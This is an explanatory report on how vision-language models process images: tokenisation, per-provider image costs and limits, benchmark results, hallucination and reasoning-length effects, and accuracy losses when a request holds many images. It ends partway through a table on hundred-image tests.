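# Multimodal models for questions about images and for comparing many images: what they can do and where they fail

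## How does a model turn images and a question into an answer?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text as output. Someone can send it a photograph of a circuit board and ask which capacitor has burst, or send forty screenshots of web pages and ask which one is closest to a designer's sketch. The best-known commercial VLMs of late 2026 are Claude from Anthropic, the GPT models from OpenAI and Gemini from Google. People use them in a chat window or through an API, which lets one program send work to another. A request is one call to a model, with all the images and text sent together.

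Every VLM is built around a language model, a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then computes only with vectors. It can therefore process an image alongside the words if software first converts the image into a sequence of vectors, each of the right length. The language model cannot use any detail of the image that is lost in this conversion.

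### One image, step by step

Take a square screenshot of an online shop, 1000 pixels on each side, and the question "What colour is the Buy button?"

Each model has a maximum image size, and the API shrinks any larger image before the model receives it. Software then cuts the image into a grid of small square patches, 28 pixels on a side for Claude and 32 for OpenAI's current models. A 28×28 patch has three colour values per pixel, or 2,352 numbers in total.

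Next comes the vision encoder, a neural network that turns each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's row and column. The encoder also lets the patches exchange information, so that the vector for a patch of plain orange can come to reflect that the orange belongs to a button with lettering on it. The result is one vector per patch. Such a vector is a visual token, and providers count and bill it like a text token. (Some models merge several neighbouring patches into one visual token to save computation.)

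The encoder's vectors usually have the wrong length for the language model, so a small network converts them, a step called projection. The big commercial developers publish little about how their models work, but open models show the design. LLaVA-1.5, which researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft released in 2023, shrinks every image to 336×336 pixels and cuts it into a 24×24 grid of patches, each 14×14 pixels, giving 576 visual tokens. Its encoder produces 1,024 numbers per patch, and a two-layer network converts these to the 4,096 numbers per token that the smaller version of its language model takes. Current models use far more tokens per image.

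The visual tokens and the tokens of the question now form one sequence, and the language model passes it through dozens of layers. The central operation in each layer is attention, which lets one token draw information from others. From the vector of each token i the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight of token j for token i is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Token i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. If the query from the word "button" fits the keys of the patches where the button lies, those patches get large weights, and their content flows into the vector for "button".

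In most language models, a token can use information only from the tokens before it. If the question comes after the image, it can draw on every patch, but the model processes the patches without information from the question. If the question comes first, it can influence how the model processes the patches. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to image input for Claude, recommends putting images before text, whereas Google's *Image understanding*, the equivalent guide for Gemini, recommends putting the text first when there is a single image.

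Finally, the model writes its answer one token at a time. After the final layer, it turns the vector at the end of the sequence into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, perhaps "Orange", appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next one. Most current models write out some reasoning this way before they answer. No step in the loop checks the finished sentence against the picture, so the model can write a fluent sentence about something the picture does not contain.

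Some models fuse image and text earlier. Adept's Fuyu-8B (2023) has no separate vision encoder and feeds a simple projection of the patches straight into the language model. Meta's Chameleon (2024) converts a 512×512 image into 1,024 codes from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192, and Meta trained a single network on mixed sequences of codes and words from the start. Google describes Gemini as "built to be multimodal from the ground up" but does not explain in its developer guide how the model combines images and text.

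### What an image costs

Because visual tokens take up the same space as text tokens, the size of an image determines both its price and how many others fit beside it. On Claude the rule is simple:

visual tokens = ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up. A side of 1000 pixels needs 36 patches, so the shop screenshot uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's listed price of $4 per million input tokens, a thousand such images cost about $5.18.

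Claude 4.7 and later models accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and up to 4,784 visual tokens. For older Claude models, both limits are 1,568. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the API finds the largest size that keeps the image's proportions and meets both limits, then pads the bottom and right edges with empty pixels up to the next multiple of 28. For nearly all photographs and screenshots, the token limit determines the size. An A4 page scanned at 1075×1520 pixels has both sides under 1,568, but it would need 2,145 tokens, so an older Claude model receives it at 924×1307. Developers who ask Claude for an object's position need to scale the coordinates back, because they refer to the shrunken image.

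OpenAI counts the 32×32-pixel patches in an image and multiplies the count by a factor that depends on the model to get the number of tokens. For GPT-6 Astra (`gpt-6-astra` in the API), the factor is 1.2, so a 1024×1024 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and uses 1,229 tokens. Developers also choose a level of detail. At "low", the API fits the image within 512×512 pixels. At "high", it shrinks the image to at most 2,500 patches, or 3,000 tokens. At "original", it keeps nearly every image at full size.

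If a developer doesn't set a detail level, gpt-6-astra processes images as it would at "original". A 12-megapixel phone photo of 4000×3000 pixels then covers 125 × 94 = 11,750 patches, or 14,100 tokens, nearly five times the maximum at high detail. The API also rejects any image above 30,000 patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000×6000 image on the slightly older GPT-5.6. At original detail the image needs 35,344 patches and the API rejects it, while at high detail the API accepts it and uses 2,500 patches.

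Gemini uses a third approach, in which the number of tokens depends mainly on a resolution setting rather than the image's size. Google's *Media resolution* lists approximate figures for Gemini 4 and Gemini 3 of 280 tokens per image at low, 560 at medium, 1,120 at high (the default) and 2,240 at ultra high. Google's general image guide still gives a rule from earlier models, 258 tokens for each 768×768-pixel tile.

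### What resizing does to small text

Shrinking an image can make small print unreadable, though it does little harm to a photograph of a cat. For example, a 3840×2160 screenshot from a large monitor might have letters 12 pixels high. On Claude's high-resolution models, the API reduces it to 2576×1449, which leaves the letters about 8 pixels high. At normal spacing, a single 28-pixel patch then holds roughly fifteen characters in two or three lines, and the model has to represent them all with one vector.

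| Model and setting | Width after resizing | Height of a 12-pixel letter | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, models before 4.7 | 1,456 pixels | 4.6 pixels | 1,560 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels | 8.1 pixels | 4,784 |
| gpt-6-astra, high detail | about 2,100 pixels | about 6.6 pixels | at most 3,000 |
| gpt-6-astra, original detail | 3,840 pixels | 12 pixels | 9,792 |

On Claude, portrait pages lose more detail than landscape pages of the same width, because a taller image reaches the token limit sooner. Anthropic's published resizing code shrinks a portrait A4 page from 3,840 pixels wide to about 1,620, even for the high-resolution models, which reduces 12-pixel letters to about 5 pixels.

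Detail lost in resizing can be recovered with a new, closer image, but not by reasoning. Cutting the 3840×2160 capture into four quarters of 1920×1080 avoids resizing on Claude's newer models and keeps the letters at 12 pixels. The quarters use 4 × 2,691 = 10,764 tokens, a little over twice as many as the single shrunken image. However, a cut may split a table or chart, and Anthropic warns against cropping away visual context merely to enlarge the text. Smaller images cost less, but Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* advises against screenshots below 960×540 pixels, because they lose too much detail for the model to identify small buttons and icons accurately.

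### Several images in one request

The same mechanism works for more than one image. The visual tokens of a second image follow those of the first in the sequence, and attention can connect a patch in one image with a patch in the other. A user can therefore ask a VLM how two images differ, or which of fifty is best.

The question then has to refer to particular images, but the patches have no names. OpenAI's models do not process file names or other metadata, and Claude receives no metadata either. If a developer uploads a file called "final_version.png" and asks about "the final version", the model cannot use the file name to tell which image that is. Anthropic therefore recommends placing a short text label such as "Image 1:" immediately before each image. The label becomes a few text tokens next to the image's visual tokens, and both the question and the answer can use it to refer to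 the image.

Providers also limit the number of images. The Claude API accepts up to 600 per request, or 100 for models with a context window (the number of tokens a model can handle at once) of 200,000 tokens, and the chat site claude.ai accepts 20 per message. OpenAI allows 1,500. Google's limit for Gemini is 3,600 image files, though its *Image understanding* page for businesses that use Gemini through Google Cloud lists a limit of 3,000 for most models.

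Models often can't take as many images as these headline numbers suggest, because the tokens run out first. On Claude, 600 moderately sized images of 1000×1000 pixels do fit. They use 600 × 1,296 = 777,600 tokens and cost about $3.11. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and the other current models, which leaves room for instructions and an answer. If each image instead uses the maximum of 4,784 tokens, 209 images fill the window.

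A request to gpt-6-astra can't reach the cap of 1,500 images at ordinary image sizes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's specification page, sets a maximum of 922,000 input tokens. At 1,229 tokens per 1024×1024 image, 1,500 images would need about 1.84 million tokens, so only 750 fit. All 1,500 do fit at low detail, where an image uses at most 308 tokens. OpenAI doubles the input rate for the whole request once it passes 272,000 input tokens. With 1024×1024 images, the 222nd image passes that threshold and raises the bill from about $2.72 to about $5.46.

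Gemini can also run out of context before it reaches its limit of 3,600 images. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists a window of 1,048,576 tokens for that model, and AI Toolbox, a third-party site, lists the same figure for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. At the default of 1,120 tokens per image, about 936 images fill the window. All 3,600 fit only at the lowest setting, where they take up 1,008,000 tokens and leave little room for anything else.

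| | Images allowed per request | Tokens per image | Input the model can take | Images that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 1000×1000 pixels | 600 | 1,296 | 1,000,000 | 600 |
| gpt-6-astra, 1024×1024 pixels, high detail | 1,500 | 1,229 | 922,000 | 750 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 3,600 | about 1,120 | 1,048,576 | about 936 |

When a Claude request holds more than 20 images, a stricter size limit applies to every image, and Anthropic recommends keeping both sides at or below 3,000 pixels. Images from earlier in a conversation count towards the 20 because each new turn sends the whole history again. The Claude API also limits each request to 128 megabytes, so 600 images sent inside the request can average only about 213 kilobytes each. Developers can avoid this by uploading the files beforehand and sending references to them. Even when a request fits within these limits,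 accuracy tends to fall as images are added.

### Embedding models and search

Like a VLM, an embedding model splits an image into patches and passes them through an encoder, but it outputs an embedding instead of text. An embedding is a single list of numbers, typically several hundred to a few thousand long, that represents a whole image, text or piece of code, so that similar items get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Developers can train one model on matching pairs (contrastive training) so that it places several kinds of data in the same vector space. A program can then compare a screenshot directly with the code that draws it. A VLM can explain that two screenshots differ only in the colour of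 a button, but it has to process every visual token of both images for each comparison. An embedding model gives one number for the pair and no explanation, but a program can compute each item's embedding once, store it, and then compare a new query with millions of items in a fraction of a second.

A retrieve-then-read pipeline has two parts. The retriever finds the items in a collection that are closest to a query, usually by comparing embeddings. The reader, a VLM, receives those items with the question and writes the answer. Suppose a company keeps 100,000 screenshots of its software, each 1000×1000 pixels, and an engineer wants to know which ones show an error message covering the menu. Sending them all to Claude Opus 5.5 would take 129.6 million tokens over at least 167 requests and cost about $518 for one question. A retriever that passes on only the 20 closest matches cuts this to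 25,920 tokens and about ten cents, but if the right screenshot is not among the 20, the reader cannot find it.

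## How reliably do models answer questions about one image?

The best models of late 2026 answer questions about dense documents well. They do much worse when the answer depends on exactly where a line or mark lies, though they are improving fast. Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, met 85% of the grading criteria on a test of professional PDFs but gave an acceptable answer to only 43% of questions about specialist charts. Two months later, its successor gave acceptable answers to 73% of the same chart questions.

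### What the newest models score

The chart test is Chartography, from the data company Surge AI. It has 100 tasks on chart types that older tests rarely include, such as Kaplan–Meier curves (which plot the share of patients still alive over time), candlestick charts of share prices, contour maps and wind roses. People can read some of these charts more precisely than others, so experts set an acceptable range for each answer. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 73.4% for that model, 72.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra). With 100 tasks, the sampling error on a score near 72% is about 4.5 percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank the three models reliably.

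The pace of improvement is clearer. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the safety and capabilities report published with the model, Anthropic gives Chartography scores of 29.6% for Claude Opus 5, 36.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 42.6% for Fable 5.1, all from 2026. The Fable 5.2 page lists Fable 5.1 at 44.8%. In its 9 November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic names vision among the areas it improved.

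The models got all these scores without tools, answering from the image and their own written reasoning. Anthropic also ran Fable 5.1 with tools that let it crop the image and run code on the file.

| Test | Task | Fable 5.1 without tools | Fable 5.1 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Read values off specialist charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Write code that rebuilds a machine part from rendered views | 0.437 | 0.843 |
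| GDP.pdf | Carry out professional tasks using dense PDFs | 85.4% | 85.1% |

BenchCAD covers 106 families of industrial parts. The score is the volume shared by the model's part and the true part, divided by the total volume the two fill together, so 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0.437 usually means a recognisable part with wrong proportions or missing features. Tools roughly doubled the scores on both tests of exact measurement but made no difference on the documents.

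GDP.pdf, also from Surge AI, consists of 100 real prompts with their PDFs from ten fields, including finance, law and healthcare. A model might have to look up a dose in a table that runs over several pages, or reconcile figures across quarterly filings. The 85% is the average share of grading criteria met, which is a lenient measure. On a legal benchmark in the same system card, with a median of 56 criteria per task, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria but met all of them on only 19.1% of tasks. Most GDP.pdf answers could therefore contain at least one mistake even with an average of 85%.

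For screenshots, the main test is OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Version 2.0 has 108 long tasks. Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available partial credit and completed 41.7% of the tasks in full. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the task files have changed between releases and OpenAI's figures aren't directly comparable with Fable 5.1's. On part of the newer version 2.1, Anthropic lists partial-credit scores of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A model must identify most buttons, menus and text correctly to score this high. But during an OSWorld task, a model that clicks the wrong button can often take another screenshot and correct the mistake, which it can't do when answering a single question about a single screenshot.

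### Small details, lines, position and rotation

Chart reading shows why small details are hard. If a chart's vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 over 800 pixels, each unit takes up 8 pixels, and one of Claude's 28-pixel patches spans 3.5 units. To read a value to within one unit, the model needs the curve's position within the patch, which the patch's vector may not record precisely. With tools, the model can enlarge the region so that the same stretch of curve covers many patches, or measure the pixels with code.

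Researchers have also tested this weakness with questions about pictures that need no outside knowledge. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues drew simple shapes and asked whether two circles overlapped, how often two lines crossed, and which letter of a word was circled. People make almost no mistakes on these questions. Four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged just under 60%, and they did worst when shapes touched, overlapped or lay close together. BLINK, released the same year by Fu, Hu and colleagues, has 14 visual tasks, such as judging which of two marked points in a photograph is nearer to the camera. People averaged 95.7% and GPT-4V 51.3%, while guessing would score about 38%.

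Those scores are from models that are now several generations old, and Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 doesn't include either test. The closest test in the table is Chartography, which requires a model to follow lines that cross and run close together. Scores on it rose from 29.6% to 73.4% within 2026, which suggests that the old weakness has shrunk considerably, though the best model still misses about a quarter of the charts.

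Models have a related problem with exact position. A model may correctly report that a button is in the top right corner but be unable to give its coordinates to within a few pixels. OpenAI gives chess as an example of a task its models do poorly. Moving a knight one square makes the position wrong, but a description of the picture would stay almost the same.

Models also misjudge how images are rotated. In *RotBench* (2025), Niu, Cho and colleagues turned 350 photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked models for the angle. Most models recognised upright pictures and some recognised upside-down ones, but none, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reliably distinguish 90 degrees from 270. A sideways scan is therefore a risk even when its text is sharp.

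The developers warn about low-quality images but give no measurements. Anthropic says that Claude may make mistakes on images under 200 pixels; a 200×200 image produces only 64 visual tokens. The company also warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially after repeated compression.

### Objects that are not there, and answers that ignore the image

An object hallucination is a statement by the model about an object, count or property that the image does not show. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues measured these hallucinations with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?", half of them about absent objects. They chose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture, such as a fork when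 the picture shows a plate. The accuracy of InstructBLIP, an open model, fell from nearly 90% with random objects to under 75% with objects that usually appear together, because it more often said that the absent object was there.

The likely cause is the language model's training on text, where it learned which words tend to occur together. This affects the probability of each word it writes, so if the visual tokens give a weak signal, the model writes the usual word. Researchers call this reliance on language priors, and it can produce correct answers as well as wrong ones.

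Models can answer some questions correctly without using the image, which inflates test scores. In 2017, Goyal, Khot and colleagues examined a popular dataset of questions about photographs. A program could correctly answer 87% of the questions that began "Do you see a…" by always saying "yes". "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". The problem persisted in harder tests. In 2024, Chen, Li and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Pro on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about diagrams and other figures, without the images. The model still answered about 43% correctly.

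A harder version, MMMU-Pro, drops the questions that text-only models could answer and offers up to ten answer options instead of four. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 5 outperformed all other models on MMMU-Pro. But Opus 5 scored 29.6% on Chartography without tools, so a model that can apply expert knowledge and reason about a diagram evidently may still fail to read a value off one.

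Models often miscount when an image contradicts their prior knowledge. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues edited pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked models to count. Five leading models of the time averaged 17% correct across seven subject areas, and most of the wrong answers were the number for the normal object. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the background, so the surroundings had evidently been prompting the usual answer. Models could make the same error when a user asks how many buttons a familiar app has or whether a well-known logo looks right.

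### Telling a perception error from a reasoning error

A model may answer wrongly because it misread the image, or because it read the image correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. The final answer looks the same either way, but changing the input one piece at a time helps to separate the two causes.

| Change to the input | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Accuracy stays about the same | The model answers from the question or prior knowledge |
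| Replace the image with an accurate description | Accuracy rises sharply | The model misreads the image |
| Replace the image with an accurate description | Accuracy stays low | The model lacks the knowledge or reasons badly |
| Edit the image to contradict common knowledge | Accuracy collapses | Prior knowledge overrides the image |

If the description's author knows the question, the text can give the answer away, and if not, it may leave out the detail needed to answer it. Documents avoid much of this difficulty because software can extract their text without anyone deciding what to include. Anthropic's system card contains a rough comparison for OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 hard questions about historical US Treasury bulletins. Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% with the documents as extracted text. When the software company Databricks tested the closely related Claude Fable 5 with the documents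 as images, it scored 57.9%. The two companies also used different test software, so the nine-point gap is only an estimate of how much reading from images lowers accuracy. Mythos 5 missed about a third of the questions even with extracted text, and misread images can't explain those errors.

Comparing a model's results with and without tools can also help identify the causes of its errors. Fable 5.1's Chartography score doubled when it could crop and measure, so most of its mistakes without tools came from reading values off the chart. Tools did not change its GDP.pdf score, so its errors there probably have other causes.

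### When longer reasoning reduces visual accuracy

In mathematics and programming, a model generally does better when it reasons for longer before it answers, but with images, longer reasoning can make its answers less accurate. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied three open models trained to reason about images: R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. Each has seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by commercial standards.

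The researchers cut off each model's reasoning at various commas, full stops and line breaks and prompted it to answer at once, to measure accuracy at every stage from no reasoning to full reasoning. Two of the tests relied heavily on logic (MathVerse and LogicVista) and two on visual detail (MMStar and HallusionBench, which includes optical illusions and edited images). Early reasoning raised accuracy on all four, but the gains later levelled off and partly reversed. On MMStar and HallusionBench, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, which cancelled almost all of the gain from reasoning.

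GPT-5 then sorted Vision-R1's wrong answers by cause. Misread visual details accounted for 55% of them, faulty logic for 33%, and missing or wrong knowledge for the rest. In many of these perception errors, the model had given the right answer at an earlier cut-off and then changed it. The paper puts these cases at 32%, apparently of all errors, since it also describes them as the majority of perception errors.

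That figure is generous, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because they counted an error as recoverable if any earlier cut-off produced the right answer. A model that wavers between the two answers to a yes-or-no question will pass that test by luck. The drop in the accuracy curve is better evidence because it doesn't depend on picking the best stopping point for each question.

Their explanation is "visual forgetting". In an example from MathVerse, the share of attention that went to visual tokens fell steadily to almost zero as Vision-R1 reasoned. Some of that decline would happen even if the model spread its attention evenly, because reasoning makes the sequence longer. An image of 1,000 visual tokens makes up 95% of the sequence next to a 50-token question, but only a third of it after 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

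Tian and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by reinserting the image at four points during the reasoning, or by inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back". Attention to the image jumped each time, and both methods reduced the late decline. Repeating the image worked better, ending about 1.5 points above ordinary reasoning. The results support the explanation, but such a small gain leaves most perception errors in place.

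Their main remedy, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), changes the training. The developers of such models typically use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers in the right format. VAPO adds a reward for keeping track of the image:

1. GPT-5 writes true and false statements about each training image without knowing the question.
2. During training, software cuts the model's reasoning at 20 random points and asks at each one whether one of the statements is true.
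3. The model's score is the weighted share of correct judgements. A judgement at relative position x in the reasoning, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, has weight exp(1.5x), so one at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start.
4. The model receives this score, multiplied by 0.1, as a bonus only if its final answer is correct. Otherwise it could collect the bonus by writing very short reasoning.

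Tian and colleagues applied VAPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and compared the result with the other seven-billion-parameter models.

| Model | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.9 | 50.0 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Vision-R1 | 61.4 | 49.5 |
| Vision-R1 with the image repeated | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| VAPO-Thinker | 63.0 | 57.4 |

Two of the reasoning models scored below plain Qwen on one test each. VLAA-Thinker was five points lower on MMStar, and Vision-R1 was half a point lower on HallusionBench. VAPO-Thinker beat all the others on both tests. Its lead was smaller in mathematics, where it averaged 51.1% over six tests against 49.1% for Vision-R1. GPT-5 averaged 76.1% on the same six, so these models are far weaker than even the commercial models of 2025.

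Evidence from stronger models is mixed. In the study with the edited logos and animals, counting accuracy rose to about 40% with more reasoning and then fell, which fits the pattern. By contrast, Anthropic's results for 2026 models on BenchCAD, a harder task, show scores rising substantially as a developer raises the effort setting, which controls how much computation the model spends on an answer. The rise is steepest when the model has tools to check its work visually. On Chartography, Anthropic found that letting a model crop and analyse the image with code can be much more cost-effective than simply letting it reason. Longer reasoning seems to help most when the model can go back to the image, and there is less reason to expect a benefit on a simple question about what a picture shows.

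### What Anthropic and OpenAI list as limitations

Both companies publish lists of known weaknesses in their developer guides, and they overlap on rotation, position, counting and medical scans.

| Weakness | Anthropic, on Claude | OpenAI, on its models |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | May hallucinate or make mistakes | May misinterpret rotated or upside-down text and images |
| Exact position | Coordinates are approximate | Struggles with precise positions, such as in chess |
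| Counting | Approximate, especially for many small objects | May be approximate |
| Small text | Make sure it is legible | Enlarge it, or use original detail |
| Line styles and colours | Not listed | May struggle to tell solid, dashed and dotted lines apart in graphs |
| Non-Latin scripts | Not listed | May do less well on text such as Japanese or Korean |
| Panoramic and fisheye images | Not listed | Struggles |
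| AI-generated images | Cannot tell whether an image is AI-generated | Not listed |
| Medical scans | Not designed for complex scans such as CT or MRI | Not suitable |

A gap in a company's column doesn't mean its models are free of the problem. Neither company gives an error rate for any item, and Anthropic's single list covers every model from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.2. Two of those models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, differ by more than 40 points on Chartography, so the list is useful for deciding which kinds of question to check but is little help in estimating how often a particular model will get them wrong.

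Anthropic mentions hallucination only for low-quality, rotated or very small images, while OpenAI warns generally of incorrect descriptions. The experiments with absent forks and four-stripe logos used clear pictures. Neither company lists the risk that a model may report what a familiar object normally looks like instead of what the picture shows, and a sharper image would do little to prevent that error.

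## How much accuracy is lost when a request holds many images?

Adding images to a request can lower a model's accuracy far more than small or half-hidden objects do. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 91.4% of easy questions about whether an object was present, but only 55.3% when the request held eight images. The loss varies with the model and the number of images. It also depends on the question, because confusing two images makes some answers wrong but doesn't affect others.

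### Three kinds of question

Suppose someone sends a model eight screenshots of the same app. "Does any of them show an error message?" is a gathering question. The model has to collect facts from all the images, but it doesn't matter which image each fact came from. "Does Image 3 have more buttons than Image 5?" is a comparing question, which requires the model to keep facts from two named images apart. "Which screenshot has a red Delete button?" is a finding question. A model that detects the button but attributes it to the neighbouring screenshot gets this question wrong, though it would correctly say that one of the screenshots has a red Delete button.

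Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, built a test called MIOH around this distinction. It combines the three kinds of question with four tasks: whether an object is present, how many there are, whether an object has a certain property (a red car), and where it is relative to something else (a dog next to a cat). Software used 26 templates to generate more than 26,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, and three annotators checked each one. About 20,000 passed, and the researchers drew a balanced set of 3,484 questions about 11,732 images from these. Because counts were hard even for people to check, the researchers used only images with at most five objects to count.

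Besides easy questions, MIOH has three added difficulties:

- **Hard-to-see objects.** The object is there, but it is small, partly hidden or unusual in appearance.
- **Misleading scenes.** The object is absent from a scene where it would normally appear, such as a kitchen without a frying pan.
- **More images.** The reported results use eight images. The sample questions in the paper mostly have two or four.

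Min and colleagues tested GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27 open models with at most nine billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% overall and GPT-5 63.1%, while the average across all 29 models was 36.1%. Most questions have four or five answer options, so guessing would score 20% to 25% on them. The average includes some very weak results, such as the 5.9% that the open model MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2.5 scored on counting. That is well below chance, probably because the model often failed to answer in the required form.

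| Task | GPT-5, easy | GPT-5, eight images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | Gemini 2.5 Pro, eight images | All 29 models, easy | All 29 models, eight images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 91.4% | 55.3% | 83.0% | 56.4% | 62.4% | 30.0% |
| Counting | 55.0% | 35.7% | 64.4% | 40.0% | 24.3% | 20.5% |
| Property | 65.8% | 45.8% | 62.9% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Position | 88.5% | 34.1% | 80.8% | 37.6% | 46.9% | 22.2% |

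The other two difficulties reduced the best models' accuracy much less. On presence, GPT-5 lost 3 points in misleading scenes, 13 points with hard-to-see objects and 36 points with eight images. Its largest drop was 54 points, on position. To answer "In which image is the dog next to the cat?", a model has to relate two objects within one image without pairing a dog from one photograph with a cat from another.

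With eight images, the average model does no better than guessing on counting and position questions. Its counting score declined only slightly because it was already close to chance on the easy questions, so the small decline doesn't show that counting is robust.

Finding questions were the hardest kind, with an average accuracy of 34.2%, which fell to 26.7% when the question was about an object's property. Min and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model often recognises that a red car, for example, appears somewhere in the set but can't say in which image. However, comparing questions lost the most accuracy with eight images, and gathering questions lost the least, according to the paper's supplement.

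The supplement also gives examples in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed because no image fitted the description. In one, the question was which of four images showed a cow behind a dog, and the right answer was "None of the above". One wrong answer showed a zebra instead of a cow, and another showed a cow and a dog in the wrong arrangement. A model could make the same mistake when a user asks "Which of these screenshots shows the bug?" and none of them does.

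### Asking about each image separately

A request with eight images gives a model eight chances to make a mistake, so accuracy could fall even if the model handled each image as well as it would alone. Min and colleagues tested this by asking whether an object appeared in any of a set of images, first in a single request and then in a separate request for each image, with the answers combined. Separate requests gave better results for every model in the comparison. They conclude that processing the images together adds errors beyond those that accumulate from image to image.

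Some arithmetic supports that conclusion, because separate requests accumulate errors as well. Suppose a model wrongly reports an absent object in 2% of images, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm over n images is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which comes to 15% for eight images, 33% for 20 and 87% for 100. The separate requests in the experiment carried this kind of error and still did better, so accumulation alone can't account for the gap. The same figures also show why separate requests are no cure for large collections. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 100 images below 10%, the model's error rate per image would have to be about 0.1%.

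The experiment is less conclusive about where the extra errors come from. The combined answer is "yes" if the model says "yes" to any image, so a model that tends to overlook things gets eight chances to notice the object instead of one. Part of the advantage may come from this rule for combining answers. The experiment also tested only whether an object was present, and the method doesn't carry over directly to a question such as "Which of these two logos is darker?", because no single image contains the answer.

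Min and colleagues attribute the problem to combining information across images. Qiao, Pan and colleagues found in *LIVE* (November 2026) that extra images can lower accuracy even when there is nothing to combine. Their test has 42,038 yes-or-no questions about 488 groups of four everyday photographs. Some questions concern only one of the four, such as whether there is a bicycle in image A. The researchers asked these questions again after removing two of the three irrelevant photographs.

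The test used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true "yes" cases a model catches with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. With only two images in the request, F1 rose for 10 of 11 models when the photographs were similar to each other and for 9 of 11 when they were unrelated. The average gain was 0.027 in both settings, and the largest was 0.096. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024 and the only commercial one in the test, did slightly worse with fewer images. Two irrelevant photographs evidently lower the scores of many small models but not of a strong one such as GPT-4o.

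When the number of images rose from five to ten, all 11 models became less accurate on unrelated photographs and nine became less accurate on similar ones. Unrelated photographs were generally harder. InternVL-2.5-26B, an open model, scored 0.912 on recognising objects in similar photographs and 0.815 in unrelated ones, though GPT-4o scored almost the same on both (0.974 and 0.971). Shuffling the images changed F1 by only 0.008 on average, far less than removing irrelevant images did.

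Qiao and colleagues also found that weak models in this setting mostly miss things that are there. On position questions about unrelated photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an accuracy of 58.8% but an F1 of only 0.237. The correct answer was "yes" half the time, so the model must have been saying "no" to nearly everything. All 11 models also did worse when a question asked whether something was in any of the images than when it asked whether it was in each of them. The gap was 11 points even for GPT-4o (87.3% against 98.3%). A model can correctly answer "no" to an "each" question after finding one image without the object, but a correct "yes" to an "any" question may depend on noticing one object in one image.

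### From one image to a hundred

MIOH and LIVE stop at about ten images, but providers accept hundreds. Visual Haystacks, a test from 2024, covers longer sets. It has 1,000 questions such as "For the image with a cow, is there a truck?" In its basic form, exactly one image in the set is relevant, so the model has to find the image with the cow and then check it for a truck. The answer is always "yes" or "no", so guessing scores 50%. *ReToken* (Xiao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for sets of up to 100 images.

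| Images in the request | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.4% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
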